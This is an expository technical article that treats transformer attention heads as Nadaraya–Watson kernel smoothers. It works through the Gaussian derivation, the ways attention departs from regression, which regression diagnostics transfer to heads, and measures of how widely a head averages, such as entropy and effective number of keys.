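# Kernel-smoothing diagnostics for transformer attention heads

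## Kernel smoothing, regression diagnostics and attention heads

Kernel smoothing methods estimate a quantity at one point by averaging the observations near it. Attention heads move information between the words of a text in a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models. Like a kernel smoother, a head computes a weighted average for each word, using vectors from that word and the words before it. Statisticians have studied such averages since the 1960s and have standard diagnostics for how widely an average spreads its weight, how closely it follows the data and which observations it depends on most. These diagnostics might also show what an attention head does with its input.

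### Regression by local averaging

A regression problem starts with pairs of numbers, $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_n, y_n)$. Each $x_j$ is an input, such as the dose of a drug, and each $y_j$ is a noisy response, such as the change in a patient's cholesterol. The task is to predict the response at a new input $x$. The usual model is $y_j = m(x_j) + \varepsilon_j$, where $m$ is an unknown function and $\varepsilon_j$ is noise that averages to zero. *Regression* (Shalizi, 2024) shows that the prediction with the smallest expected squared error is $m(x)$, the mean response among all cases with input $x$. The data rarely contain even one observation at exactly $x$, let alone enough to average, so any method has to use observations at nearby inputs.

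In 1964 E. A. Nadaraya and Geoffrey Watson independently proposed the same way of borrowing. Choose a kernel $K$, a function that is large when two inputs are close and shrinks as they move apart, and use it to weight the responses:

$$\hat m(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{K(x, x_j)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} K(x, x_l)}\, y_j$$

This is the Nadaraya–Watson estimator. The denominator makes the weights sum to one. A common kernel is the Gaussian, $K(x, x_j) = \exp(-\|x - x_j\|^2 / 2h^2)$, where $h$ is the bandwidth, the width of the neighbourhood over which the estimator averages.

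A small illustration helps. Take three observations at inputs 0, 1.58 and 1.97, with responses 1, 4 and 10, and set the bandwidth to 1. For a prediction at $x = 0$ the kernel values are 1, 0.287 and 0.144. Dividing each by their total gives weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so the estimate is

$$0.7 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 10 = 2.5$$

Doing the same at the other two inputs gives two more rows of weights. Stacked up, the rows form the smoother matrix $S$, and multiplying $S$ by the column of responses produces all the fitted values at once:

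$$\hat y = S y = \begin{pmatrix} 0.70 & 0.20 & 0.10 \\ 0.13 & 0.45 & 0.42 \\ 0.07 & 0.45 & 0.48 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 4 \\ 10 \end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 \\ 6.1 \\ 6.7 \end{pmatrix}$$

Tibshirani and Wasserman (2019), in *Nonparametric Regression*, call a method a linear smoother if its fitted values take the form $Sy$ with the inputs held fixed. Entry $S_{ij}$ is the weight of response $j$ in fitted value $i$. The fitted values are linear in the responses, but the fitted curve can be nonlinear in the inputs. Because $S$ depends on the inputs and the kernel, not on the responses, a statistician can work out how a smoother will weight the responses before observing them. Most classical diagnostics start from this matrix.

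### Bias, variance and bandwidth

In the illustration the smoother has dragged the response of 10 down to 6.7 and lifted the response of 1 to 2.5. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much of the original spread was noise. The expected squared error of a prediction at $x$ splits into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y - \hat m(x))^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \big(m(x) - \mathbb{E}[\hat m(x)]\big)^2 + \mathrm{Var}[\hat m(x)]$$

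The first part, $\sigma^2$, is the noise in the new response, which no method can remove. The second is the squared bias, where the bias is the method's average error over many data sets. The third is the variance, which measures how much the method's estimate changes from one data set to the next.

If the noise terms are uncorrelated and each has variance $\sigma^2$, a linear smoother's estimate has variance $\sigma^2$ times the sum of the squared weights. With weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 that sum is 0.54, so averaging removes a little under half of the noise variance. Equal weights would reduce the variance to $\sigma^2/3$, but they would also give an estimate of 5 at a point where the only response is 1. If the true function climbs from left to right, that estimate is badly biased.

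Bandwidth controls this trade-off. *Queries, Keys, and Values*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, demonstrates it on 40 noisy observations of the curve $2\sin x + x$ between 0 and 5. At a bandwidth of 0.1, the estimate follows individual noisy points. At 2.0, it flattens towards a horizontal line at the mean of all the responses. At 0.5, it follows the true curve closely except near the two ends, where all the neighbouring points lie on one side.

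For one-dimensional inputs and a reasonably smooth $m$, Tibshirani and Wasserman give a squared bias of order $h^4$ and a variance of order $1/(nh)$. The bandwidth that best balances the two is proportional to $n^{-1/5}$, so halving it requires 32 times as much data.

A biased model can predict better than one with the correct form. Shalizi simulates 20 observations of a function that varies very slightly around 1, with noise fifty times larger than the variation. On new data, predicting the average of the responses gives a typical error of 0.54, while fitting a sine wave of exactly the right frequency gives 0.55. The sine wave does marginally worse because estimating its amplitude from so few points adds more error through variance than it removes through bias.

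### Four tools for inspecting a fit

Each standard diagnostic was developed to address a specific problem with fits like these. Bandwidth is the first thing to check when an estimate looks too jagged or too flat. Effective degrees of freedom measure how readily the fitted values change with the data, so they reveal when a fit looks accurate only because it is flexible enough to follow noise. In ordinary linear regression, they equal the number of coefficients. Leverage identifies observations with predictor values so unusual that the fit is almost forced to pass near them.

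Influence measures identify observations whose removal would noticeably change the result. A high-leverage point isn't necessarily influential, since it may lie far from the other points but close to the value predicted by a fit to them. R. Dennis Cook introduced a widely used deletion measure for linear regression in 1977. Hampel (1974) had already used what is essentially the first derivative of an estimator to study how robust it is to small disturbances in the data, in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*.

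### Inside one attention head

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector. Each layer then adds to that vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total, including the starting vector, the token's residual stream. Attention heads are the parts that carry information from one token's stream to another's.

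*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation, and its attention head is still the standard starting point. Let $x_i$ now stand for the residual stream at token $i$. The head computes its output in these steps.

1. It multiplies $x_i$ by three learned matrices to get a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The query and the keys determine which tokens the head will draw on. The values are the material it averages.
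2. For token $i$ it scores every token $j$ by the dot product of query and key, divided by the square root of their dimension: $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}$.
3. It sets the score to $-\infty$ wherever $j$ comes later in the text than $i$. This is the causal mask. A model that learns to predict the next token must not have access to that token, and the mask closes off the route.
4. It applies the softmax, which exponentiates the scores and divides each by their total. The results are the attention weights $A_{ij}$. They are positive for permitted tokens, zero for masked ones, and sum to one for each query.
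5. It takes the weighted average of the values, $r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
6. It multiplies $r_i$ by an output matrix $W_O$, the output projection, and adds the result to the residual stream at token $i$.

The division in step 2 keeps the typical size of the scores from growing with $d_k$. If the components of a query and a key are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance $d_k$. In the base model of Vaswani and colleagues, $d_k$ is 64, so unscaled scores would typically be around 8 in size, enough for the softmax to put nearly all the weight on one token. They suspected that gradients would then become too small for training to work well. Dividing by 8 brings the typical score back to about 1.

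The same model has eight heads in each attention layer. Each head's direct contribution is a separate term in a sum, so it can be inspected on its own. The heads look entangled in the original description, which joins their results end to end and multiplies the long vector by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that the arithmetic is identical if each head multiplies its result by its own slice of that matrix and adds the product to the stream.

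### The two formulas together

Writing out steps 2 to 5 in one line gives

$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d_k})}\, v_j$$

which has the same form as the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, with $\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})$ in the place of the kernel.

| Kernel regression | Attention head |
|---|---|
| new input $x$ | query $q_i$ |
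| observed inputs $x_j$ | keys $k_j$ |
| responses $y_j$ | values $v_j$ |
| kernel $K(x, x_j)$ | $\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k})$ |
| bandwidth $h$ | the divisor $\sqrt{d_k}$, together with the lengths of queries and keys |
| smoother matrix $S$ | attention matrix $A$ |
| fitted value $\hat m(x)$ | weighted average $r_i$, before the output projection |

Suppose that a head with 64-dimensional keys is processing the third token of a text, and that the dot products of its query with the three available keys are 15.6, 5.5 and 0. Dividing by 8 gives scores of about 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7, 2 and 1, so the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the values are the single numbers 1, 4 and 10 (in a real head they would be vectors), the output is 2.5, as in the earlier example. Unlike the smoother matrix above, $A$ contains zeros because of the mask. The first token can attend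 only to itself, so its row of $A$ is 1, 0, 0 whatever the scores are.

Shalizi, who wrote the regression text above, came to the correspondence as an outsider. In his online notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), he reports that he read the 2017 transformer paper several times and followed the mathematics, but did not understand what attention was for until he recognised it as a kernel smoother. The earliest published statement of the correspondence he could find is a 2019 paper by Tsai and colleagues. He also warns against treating this as a put-down, since people had pushed kernel methods for years without producing anything like a modern language model.

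The general textbooks *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) and *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) have since presented attention as a kernel smoother too. Both stress that training shapes the kernel, whereas a statistician would fix its form in advance. The learned kernel also need not be symmetric, so token A can give heavy weight to token B while B, as a query, gives little to A. The formulas for attention and kernel smoothing have the same form, but attention matches Gaussian kernel regression exactly only under further conditions, for instance on the lengths of the keys.

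### What auditing a head would mean

To audit a head is to learn from measurements what it reads, what it writes and whether the model depends on it.

The attention matrix is easy to plot, but it records only part of what a head reads. In the running example, the first token has 70% of the weight and the third has 10%. After the weights are multiplied by the values, the first, second and third tokens contribute 0.7, 0.8 and 1.0 to the output of 2.5, reversing their ranking by weight. *Queries, Keys, and Values* gives a more extreme case, a key with weight 0.24 whose value vector is zero. It adds nothing to the sum but still pulls the output towards zero, because it leaves less weight for the other values.

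What a head writes depends on its value and output matrices, which the attention weights don't reflect. Two heads could therefore have identical attention matrices and write unrelated things. In the 2017 base model, even a token with a weight of 1 passes on only a 64-dimensional projection of its 512-dimensional residual stream, which $W_O$ then maps back to 512 dimensions. Elhage and colleagues stress that the choice of source tokens is completely separable from the choice of what to move.

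Dependence is the hardest of the three to establish, and the analogy with regression helps least here. A fitted value is the final output of a regression, so whatever changes it changes the answer, whereas a head's output is an intermediate quantity. In GPT-3, a 96-layer language model that OpenAI released in 2020, a first-layer head's output passes through 95 more layers before it affects a prediction, and any of them might cancel it or make no use of it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some components do cancel earlier output, by reading information from the residual stream and writing back its negative. Testing whether the model depends on a head therefore requires an intervention, which means changing or removing the head's output, running the remaining layers and comparing the predictions.

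## When an attention head is a kernel smoother, and when it is not

Every attention head is a kernel smoother in the loose sense that its weights are non-negative and sum to one. A head performs Gaussian kernel regression, favouring the keys nearest to the query, only if the lengths of the keys meet a certain condition. Some classical diagnostics require only non-negative weights that sum to one. Others depend on assumptions about noise and a true function that a head in a language model doesn't normally meet.

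### From dot product to Gaussian

Expanding $\|q-k\|^2$ gives $\|q\|^2 + \|k\|^2 - 2\,q\cdot k$, so

$$q \cdot k = \tfrac12\big(\|q\|^2 + \|k\|^2 - \|q-k\|^2\big)$$

Write $d$ for the dimension of the keys. Dividing by $\sqrt d$ and exponentiating turns the sum into a product:

$$\exp\!\Big(\frac{q\cdot k}{\sqrt d}\Big) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{\|q\|^2}{2\sqrt d}\Big)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\|k\|^2}{2\sqrt d}\Big)\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{\|q-k\|^2}{2\sqrt d}\Big)$$

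The factor containing only $q$ is the same for every key in a row, so it cancels when the softmax divides by the total. The factor containing $\|q-k\|$ is a Gaussian kernel with bandwidth $h = d^{1/4}$, about 2.83 when $d$ is 64. The remaining factor, $\exp(\|k\|^2/2\sqrt d)$, multiplies each key's weight by an amount that doesn't depend on the query.

If all the keys have the same length, the multipliers cancel too, and the head is exactly a Gaussian Nadaraya–Watson estimator. *Sparse Attention as Compact Kernel Regression* (Santos, Gonçalves and colleagues, 2026) derives the case where every query and key has length 1, as a starting point for attention built on kernels that reach zero at a finite distance. With the standard scaling in 64 dimensions, that case gives the keys close to equal weights. Two vectors of length 1 are at most 2 apart, which is less than one bandwidth, so no key can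 get more than about 1.28 times the weight of another, and a head needs longer vectors to select sharply.

When the keys differ in length, the multiplier changes their relative weights. Suppose $d$ is 64 and two keys are equally far from the query, with squared lengths of 80 and 64. The difference of 16, divided by $2\sqrt{64} = 16$, gives an exponent of 1, so the longer key gets $e \approx 2.7$ times the weight of the shorter one. Length can also outweigh distance. With the same $d$, suppose the query is at 4 on one axis and two keys are at 4 and 8 on that axis, with all other coordinates zero. The key at 4 coincides with the query, but the scores are 2 and 4, so it gets a weight of 0.12 and the more distant key gets 0.88.

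Song, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Kernel Attention*, interpret the multiplier as a token's importance, separate from its similarity to the query. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, treats it as a Bayesian prior. In Chedid's model, the query is a noisy copy of one of the keys, with variance $\sqrt d$ in each coordinate, and each attention weight is the posterior probability that its key was the source. To match real attention when key lengths differ, the prior probability of each key must be proportional to $\exp(\|k\|^2/2\sqrt d)$. This is a legitimate prior, but Chedid chooses it to cancel the leftover term, so it redescribes the multiplier more than it explains it.

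Serret and Grigori (2026) state in *Kernel-based Interpolatory Methods for Context Compression of Attention Mechanisms* that the multipliers span several orders of magnitude. Their experiments use the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In 64 dimensions, two keys have multipliers that differ a thousandfold if their squared lengths differ by only about 110. With differences this large, treating the head as a plain Gaussian smoother would give badly wrong weights.

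Some of that spread, however, depends on where the origin is. Adding the same vector to every key changes the keys' lengths but not the attention weights, because it adds the same amount to every score in a row and the softmax cancels it. Serret and Grigori therefore subtract the mean key from every key, which usually makes the lengths more alike. If the keys all lie on one sphere, wherever its centre is, shifting that centre to the origin makes the head exactly Gaussian. Any 65 points in general position in 64 dimensions lie on a common sphere, so for a text of up to 65 tokens some shift will nearly always make the head exactly Gaussian, although the required centre may be far from the keys.

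A head can't in general remove the multiplier by itself, because it would need an extra key coordinate equal to $-\|k\|^2/2$, paired with a constant 1 in the query, and a linear map of the residual stream can't compute a square. *Can a Transformer Represent a Kalman Filter?* (Goel and Bartlett, 2023) proves that softmax attention can represent a Gaussian Nadaraya–Watson estimator exactly, but the construction first expands each input to include the products of all pairs of its coordinates, so the input's size grows with the square of the original dimension.

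### Kernels compared in training

Tsai, Bai and colleagues (2019), in *Transformer Dissection*, avoided the condition on lengths by using a broader definition. They describe attention in terms of a non-negative kernel, a rule for which keys each query may use, and a function that produces the values. In the original transformer, these are the exponential of the scaled dot product, the mask and the value matrix. They allow the kernel to be asymmetric and acknowledge that this departs from the strict mathematical definition. Every softmax head fits this description, so we learn little about a particular head from it until we specify the kernel.

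They compared four kernels by training models from scratch on German–English translation and on predicting text from Wikipedia. They changed only the kernel for the tokens' content, not the treatment of position. They also trained each version with the query and key matrices forced to be equal, which makes the content kernel symmetric. A higher BLEU score means more overlap with reference translations, and a lower perplexity means the model predicts text better.

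| Content kernel | BLEU, separate maps | BLEU, shared map | Perplexity, separate maps | Perplexity, shared map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | no convergence | no convergence | no convergence | no convergence |
| Squared dot product | 32.72 | 32.43 | 25.91 | 26.25 |
| Exponential (standard) | 33.98 | 33.78 | 24.10 | 24.01 |
| Gaussian | 34.26 | 34.14 | 24.13 | 24.21 |

Tsai and colleagues attribute the failure of the linear kernel to its negative values, which a kernel smoother doesn't allow. The Gaussian row effectively tests the key-length multiplier, since its models use standard attention without the multiplier and with a bandwidth smaller by a factor of $\sqrt 2$. They did about as well as the standard models, so a transformer can learn these tasks without the multiplier, but this doesn't justify ignoring the multiplier in a model trained with it.

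Forcing the query and key maps to be equal lowered the standard kernel's BLEU score by 0.20 and slightly improved its perplexity. Tsai and colleagues trained each setting from five random starts and reported the test score of the run that did best on validation data. They gave no measure of spread, so differences this small may be noise. The language model with a shared map also kept an asymmetric term for position, so it wasn't fully symmetric.

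### Separate queries and keys

The attention kernel can be asymmetric because a head compares the query projection of one token with the key projection of another. A token's query may not match its own key.

Trained models do learn asymmetric scores. In *The underlying structures of self-attention*, Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025) measured the symmetry of the product of the query and key matrices. Apart from the effect of position, the scores depend on these matrices only through their product. Decoder-only models such as GPT, LLaMA 3 and Mistral, which predict each token from earlier ones, were consistently less symmetric than encoder-only models such as BERT, which fill in missing words from the context on both sides. Saponati, Sager and colleagues attribute the difference to training, where filling in missing words uses each pair of tokens in both directions and next-token prediction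 uses it in only one.

Many results about kernels also assume that the kernel is positive semidefinite, which here would mean that, ignoring position, a token's score with itself could never be negative. Cirrincione (2026), in *Hierarchical Kernel Transformer*, checked a related condition in a small trained model with multi-resolution attention. About half the eigenvalues of the symmetric part of the query–key product were negative. A token pointing along one of the corresponding eigenvectors has a negative score with itself and a positive score with a token pointing the opposite way, which is the reverse of similarity. The model isn't a standard transformer, but its query and key maps have the usual form, and standard training wouldn't force those eigenvalues to be positive either.

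One can still compute a Nadaraya–Watson average here, since it needs only non-negative weights with a positive total. But a large weight is a less reliable sign that two tokens are alike. Santos and colleagues ran their experiments on Memory Mosaics, a transformer variant that uses one vector as both query and key, because it implements the estimator explicitly.

### Position and the causal mask

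Attention weights depend on tokens' positions as well as their content. Tsai and colleagues account for this by defining the kernel on pairs of content and position. The original transformer adds a position vector to each token's vector before the head computes queries and keys. Many later models use rotary position embedding (RoPE), which rotates pairs of coordinates in each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position. The score then depends on how far apart the tokens are. Rotation doesn't change a key's length, so its multiplier stays the same, but the distance between a given query and key vector varies with how far apart their tokens are.

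The causal mask is a larger departure from regression, where every prediction uses the same data set. In a decoder, token 5 averages over five observations and token 500 over five hundred. The mask also makes attention sensitive to the order of the data, even without position information, as Tsai and colleagues prove. Their language-modelling results suggest that this sensitivity is useful. Perplexity was 30.92 with no position encoding, about the same as the 30.97 with the original transformer's position vectors. Their own position encoding lowered it to 24.28, so the mask supplies some information about order but far from all that a model can use.

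### Values are not noisy responses

The formula for a kernel smoother's variance multiplies the noise variance by the sum of squared weights. The noise variance measures how much the responses would vary if the experiment were repeated. Value vectors have no such variance, because running a model again on the same text gives the same vectors, apart from rounding. The formula therefore doesn't apply, although the sum of squared weights is still easy to compute.

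A Gaussian kernel compares inputs by distance alone. *Supervised Learning with In-Context Prediction* (2025) points out that attention in supervised models instead learns its measure of similarity from the responses. In a language model, training adjusts queries, keys and values together to improve next-token prediction. The objective doesn't specify what one head's average should equal, so there is no target function $m$ against which to measure bias.

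Chedid supplies the missing pieces by assumption. He treats each value vector as the mean of a random quantity, which he calls a payload, and assumes that the token the payload came from is uncertain. Under those assumptions, the head's output is the estimate of the payload that minimizes expected squared error. But nobody observes a payload in a trained model, so an auditor can't check this optimality against data.

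Even a perfect estimate of the payload wouldn't guarantee a good prediction of the next token. Chedid gives the example of two equally weighted values, −1 and 1, followed by a computation that squares its input. Averaging and then squaring gives 0, while squaring and then averaging gives 1. A transformer averages first, so later layers don't receive the information that averaging removes.

### Linear only while the pattern stays fixed

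When its attention pattern is fixed, an attention head's output is linear in its values, just as a linear smoother's output is linear in its responses. For example, doubling every value vector doubles the output. But a running model computes both the pattern and the values from the residual stream, so a change in the text usually changes both.

Suppose the residual stream changes slightly at an earlier token $j$, which alters that token's value by $dv_j$ and its score for query $i$ by $ds_{ij}$. Differentiating the softmax average gives

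$$dr_i = A_{ij}\,dv_j + A_{ij}\,(v_j - r_i)\,ds_{ij}$$

A linear smoother has only the term in $dv_j$. The other term comes from the shift in the weights, and it is large when token $j$'s value is far from the current average.

The head from earlier has weights 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, values 1, 4 and 10, and an output of 2.5. If the last value rises from 10 to 11 and the weights stay fixed, the output rises to 2.6. If the same change in the residual stream also raises that token's score by 0.5, the weights become about 0.66, 0.19 and 0.15, and the output rises to 3.11, mostly because of the change in weights.

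In a regression, an analyst can change $y_j$ and leave $x_j$ alone. The equivalent for a head is to store its attention matrix, change the value vectors and recompute the average. Editing a word in the prompt is not equivalent, because it also changes that token's key and query, and in later layers it can change the vectors of every token that follows.

### Distances depend on the choice of coordinates

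Shifting the keys isn't the only way to change distances without changing attention. Take any invertible matrix $M$, and replace each query $q$ by $M^\top q$ and each key $k$ by $M^{-1}k$. Then

$$(M^\top q)\cdot(M^{-1}k) = q^\top M M^{-1} k = q\cdot k$$

Every score stays the same, so the attention matrix and the head's output do too, but the distances can change. In the earlier example, the query is at 4 and the keys are at 4 and 8. If $M$ doubles every coordinate, the query moves to 8 and the keys move to 2 and 4. The key that coincided with the query is now 6 away and the other is still 4 away, so the nearest key has changed even though the weights are still 0.12 and 0.88.

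A change of coordinates can also make equal key lengths unequal. Keys at $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ have the same length, but a matrix $M$ that doubles only the first coordinate gives them lengths of ½ and 1. Whether a head satisfies the condition for exact Gaussian regression can therefore depend on the coordinates chosen for its queries and keys. The claim that a head attends to keys within three units of the query also depends on that choice, but the claim that it puts 70% of its weight on the first token does not.

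In *Multi-Head Self Attention Is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, Morrow (2026) counts $d^2$ free dimensions in the choice of $M$, or 4,096 for a head with 64-dimensional keys. Rotations account for 2,016 of them and preserve lengths and distances. The remaining 2,080 stretch or shear the space, so two copies of a model can have the same attention but different distances. *FPTQuant* (2025) uses this kind of freedom to make language models easier to store at low precision, by merging such transformations into the query and key matrices.

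One response is to agree on a standard choice of coordinates. Morrow describes a way to rebalance the matrices so that queries and keys share the stretching equally. Morrow applied it every 200 steps while training a small model on Shakespeare, and the loss did not get worse. With a convention like this, researchers could compare distances across heads, though those distances would still be features of the convention.

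The coordinates that training produces are no more natural. Morrow shows that idealised gradient descent preserves the initial imbalance between the query and key matrices. In his runs, plain gradient descent nearly preserved it, but the widely used optimiser AdamW did not preserve it. Distances in a trained head therefore depend partly on its initial weights and its optimiser.

Position encoding restricts $M$. With RoPE, the score for tokens $i$ and $j$ contains a rotation between the query and the key, and the substitution works only if $M$ commutes with that rotation at every separation. *GaugeQuant* (2026) points out that the only rotations that qualify are those that turn each two-dimensional plane separately. Each plane can also have its own scale, which Morrow includes in his count. That leaves two numbers per plane, or 64 for a 64-dimensional head instead of 4,096. The 32 rotation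 angles don't affect distances, but the 32 scales do. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) confirms that multiplying a head's queries by a constant and dividing its keys by the same constant leaves the scores unchanged under RoPE, so the doubling example above still works.

In many models, several query heads also share one set of keys, so all the heads in a group must use the same $M$. Each attention layer of Llama 2 70B has 64 query heads in 8 groups, with 128-dimensional keys. By Morrow's formulas, the two restrictions together reduce the layer's free dimensions from 1,048,576 to 1,024, half of which still change distances.

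### Which diagnostics carry over

The lengths of value vectors are similarly arbitrary. Multiplying the value matrix by an invertible matrix, and the output matrix $W_O$ by its inverse, can change the lengths of the values but not what the head adds to the residual stream. Comparisons of size that involve values should therefore use vectors after the output projection.

| Diagnostic | What it requires | Use on a head in a language model |
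|---|---|---|
| Effective number of keys (one divided by the sum of squared weights in a row) | $A$ | Direct |
| Effective degrees of freedom, as the trace of $A$ | $A$ | Direct, for a fixed pattern |
| Leverage | $A$ | Direct, for a fixed pattern |
| Deletion effect and influence function | $A$ and the values | Direct, with sizes measured after $W_O$ |
| Bandwidth as a distance | queries, keys and a choice of coordinates | Depends on $M$ |
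| Variance and standard errors | a model of the noise | No counterpart without further assumptions |
| Bias | a true function | No counterpart without further assumptions |
| Cook's distance | residuals and a noise variance | No counterpart without further assumptions |
| Choosing a bandwidth by cross-validation | responses to predict | No counterpart without further assumptions |

The diagnostics that need only $A$ are the safest to transfer, because they don't depend on coordinates, the lengths of keys or a Gaussian kernel. Deletion effects and influence functions also need the values, but only as vectors to average, so the values don't have to be noisy measurements. Cook's distance and cross-validation compare fitted values with observed responses, and a head has no observed response to compare with its average. Bias and variance require a true function and a source of noise, which researchers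 can supply by training a transformer on synthetic regression problems.

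## Bandwidth: how widely a head averages

The temperature, the number that divides the scores before the softmax, is the closest thing to a bandwidth in the attention formula. In the standard transformer it is $\sqrt d$, which is usually the same for every head in a model, so it can't explain why one head averages over hundreds of tokens and another attends to only one.

### Why the nominal temperature says little

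The learned matrices can offset any change in temperature. If a head's query matrix and its divisor both double, the scores and the attention matrix stay the same. If only the query matrix doubles, the head becomes sharper although its nominal temperature is unchanged. In the running example, the weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would become about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02.

The spread of a head's scores often grows substantially during training, while the divisor stays fixed. Liu, Kangaslahti and Gore (2026), in *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate*, tracked the standard deviation of each head's scores through the training of Pythia, a family of open language models with published checkpoints. In many heads it was still growing late in training, roughly as the cube root of the cumulative learning rate. At that rate, eight times as much training at a constant learning rate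 doubles the standard deviation.

Liu and colleagues argue that once the top key holds almost all the weight, sharper scores reduce the loss only for queries whose top two keys are nearly tied. The share of such queries shrinks as $1/\beta$, where $\beta$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and so does the loss that further sharpening can remove. The gradient with respect to $\beta$ therefore shrinks as $1/\beta^2$, which makes $\beta$ grow as the cube root of training time. They derived this for simplified models. For the attention scores in Pythia, they compared the growth with a reference line by eye and did not fit an exponent.

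The standard deviation of the scores is a better guide to how widely a head averages than the divisor is, but the width also depends on the number of keys and how many of them score close to the top. Practitioners therefore usually measure the spread of the weights directly, row by row.

### Three measures of spread

The entropy of row $i$ is $H_i = -\sum_j A_{ij} \ln A_{ij}$, in units called nats. Its exponential, $e^{H_i}$, converts it to a number of keys, since a row with $n$ equal weights has $e^{H_i} = n$. The effective number of keys also equals $n$ for equal weights:

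$$N_i = \frac{1}{\sum_j A_{ij}^2}$$

In kernel regression, this is the number of equally weighted observations that would reduce the noise variance by the same factor. A third measure is the smallest number of keys that together hold 90% of the weight.

The table gives all three for some illustrative rows.

| Weights in the row | Exponential of entropy | Effective number of keys | Keys for 90% of the weight |
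|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 2.23 | 1.85 | 2 |
| One key at 0.5, 1,000 keys sharing the rest equally | 63 | 4 | 801 |
| 1,000 equal weights | 1,000 | 1,000 | 900 |

The measures roughly agree on the running example but differ widely on the second row. Squaring shrinks small weights the most, so the largest weights dominate the effective number. A key with weight $p$ caps it at $1/p^2$, so with $p = 0.5$ it can't exceed 4, however many other keys there are. Quadrupling the background to 4,000 keys would leave the effective number at 4, double the exponential of entropy to 126 and raise the 90% count to 3,201.

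The 90% count is easy to explain but depends on an arbitrary cut-off. At 50%, the second row needs only one key. The count can also jump when the weights barely change. If one key has a weight of 0.90 and 1,000 others share the rest equally, the count is 1. If the top weight falls to 0.89, the count rises to 92, while the effective number only rises from 1.23 to 1.26.

An auditor should therefore report the effective number together with at least one measure that is sensitive to small weights. A large gap between the two, such as 4 against 801, indicates that one key dominates while many others receive small weights.

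Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *AdaRoPE*, use a family of measures that contains the effective number:

$$\mathcal{E}_\beta = \Big(\sum_j A_{ij}^{\beta}\Big)^{1/(1-\beta)}, \qquad \beta > 1$$

Here $\beta$ is just an exponent. Setting $\beta = 2$ gives the effective number, and letting $\beta$ approach 1 gives the exponential of entropy. As $\beta$ grows without limit, the measure approaches the reciprocal of the largest weight, which is 2 for the second row.

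For a one-dimensional Gaussian smoother with many evenly spaced inputs, the effective number is about 3.54 times the bandwidth times the number of observations per unit of input. If the 40 observations between 0 and 5 in the earlier bandwidth example were evenly spaced, a bandwidth of 0.5 would average over about 14 of them and a bandwidth of 0.1 over about 3, away from the ends. A head's effective number of keys isn't quite a bandwidth because, as with any smoother, it can be large either because the window is wide or because the keys are crowded together.

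A summary of a whole head can be misleading, because the causal mask keeps values low in early rows regardless of what the head does. An average over rows can also be far from the value for every individual row. If half of a head's queries put all their weight on one key and the other half spread it equally over 1,000, the mean effective number is about 500 and the exponential of the mean entropy is about 32, although each row's effective number is either 1 or 1,000.

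### Broad and narrow heads in trained models

Early measurements on BERT showed that heads within one model differ greatly in how widely they average. *What Does BERT Look At?* (2019) reports that some heads, especially in the lower layers, typically gave no word more than 10% of their attention. Such a row has an effective number of at least 10. These heads output roughly an unordered average of the sentence. In the last layer, attention from the special first token, which BERT uses to represent the whole input, had an average entropy of 3.89 nats, equivalent to about 49 equally weighted tokens.

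In 2020, researchers studying Hopfield networks, an older model of associative memory, sorted BERT's heads into four classes by how many tokens made up 90% of a head's attention weight. Heads with a very large count were most common in the first layers. Layers 3 to 5 had many heads with a large count, layers 6 to 8 had many with a small count, and the last layers had mostly heads with a medium count.

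They then tested whether the broad heads needed their learned weights. They set every score to zero in one layer at a time, which turns each head in that layer into a plain average, and measured how well BERT still predicted missing words. This made almost no difference in the first layer, but it made the predictions much worse in the last layers. They also trained a small BERT whose first layer used fixed Gaussian weights over positions, with a learned centre and width for each position and no queries or keys. It performed about as well as the standard version. For a head in BERT-base, the same change would replace 98,304 query and key parameters with 1,024.

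Two other experiments support this, with complications. *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines) with natural language-processing* (2019) used BERT's layers to predict recordings of brain activity. Plain averaging hurt these predictions in most deep layers but improved them in shallow layers, for contexts of up to 25 words. The experiment also replaced the value matrices with the identity, so it tested more than the attention weights. In *How Far Does BERT Look At* (2020), using equal weights in the broadly attending heads of BERT-large lowered accuracy on a question-answering test by less than 10%. The drop was much larger for heads that combine broad attention with strong attention to particular tokens. The three measures disagree for rows of this kind, and equal weights would discard their peaks.

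BERT reads short passages in both directions, so its figures may not carry over to current decoder models with long contexts. Wang and colleagues measured the effective number in LLaMA-3-8B on 1,024 samples of web text. One head in the first layer averaged over a few hundred tokens, and its effective number grew almost in proportion to context length. A head in layer 29 stayed between about 1 and 2 at every length. They chose the two heads as contrasting examples, so the figures show the range but not how common each kind is.

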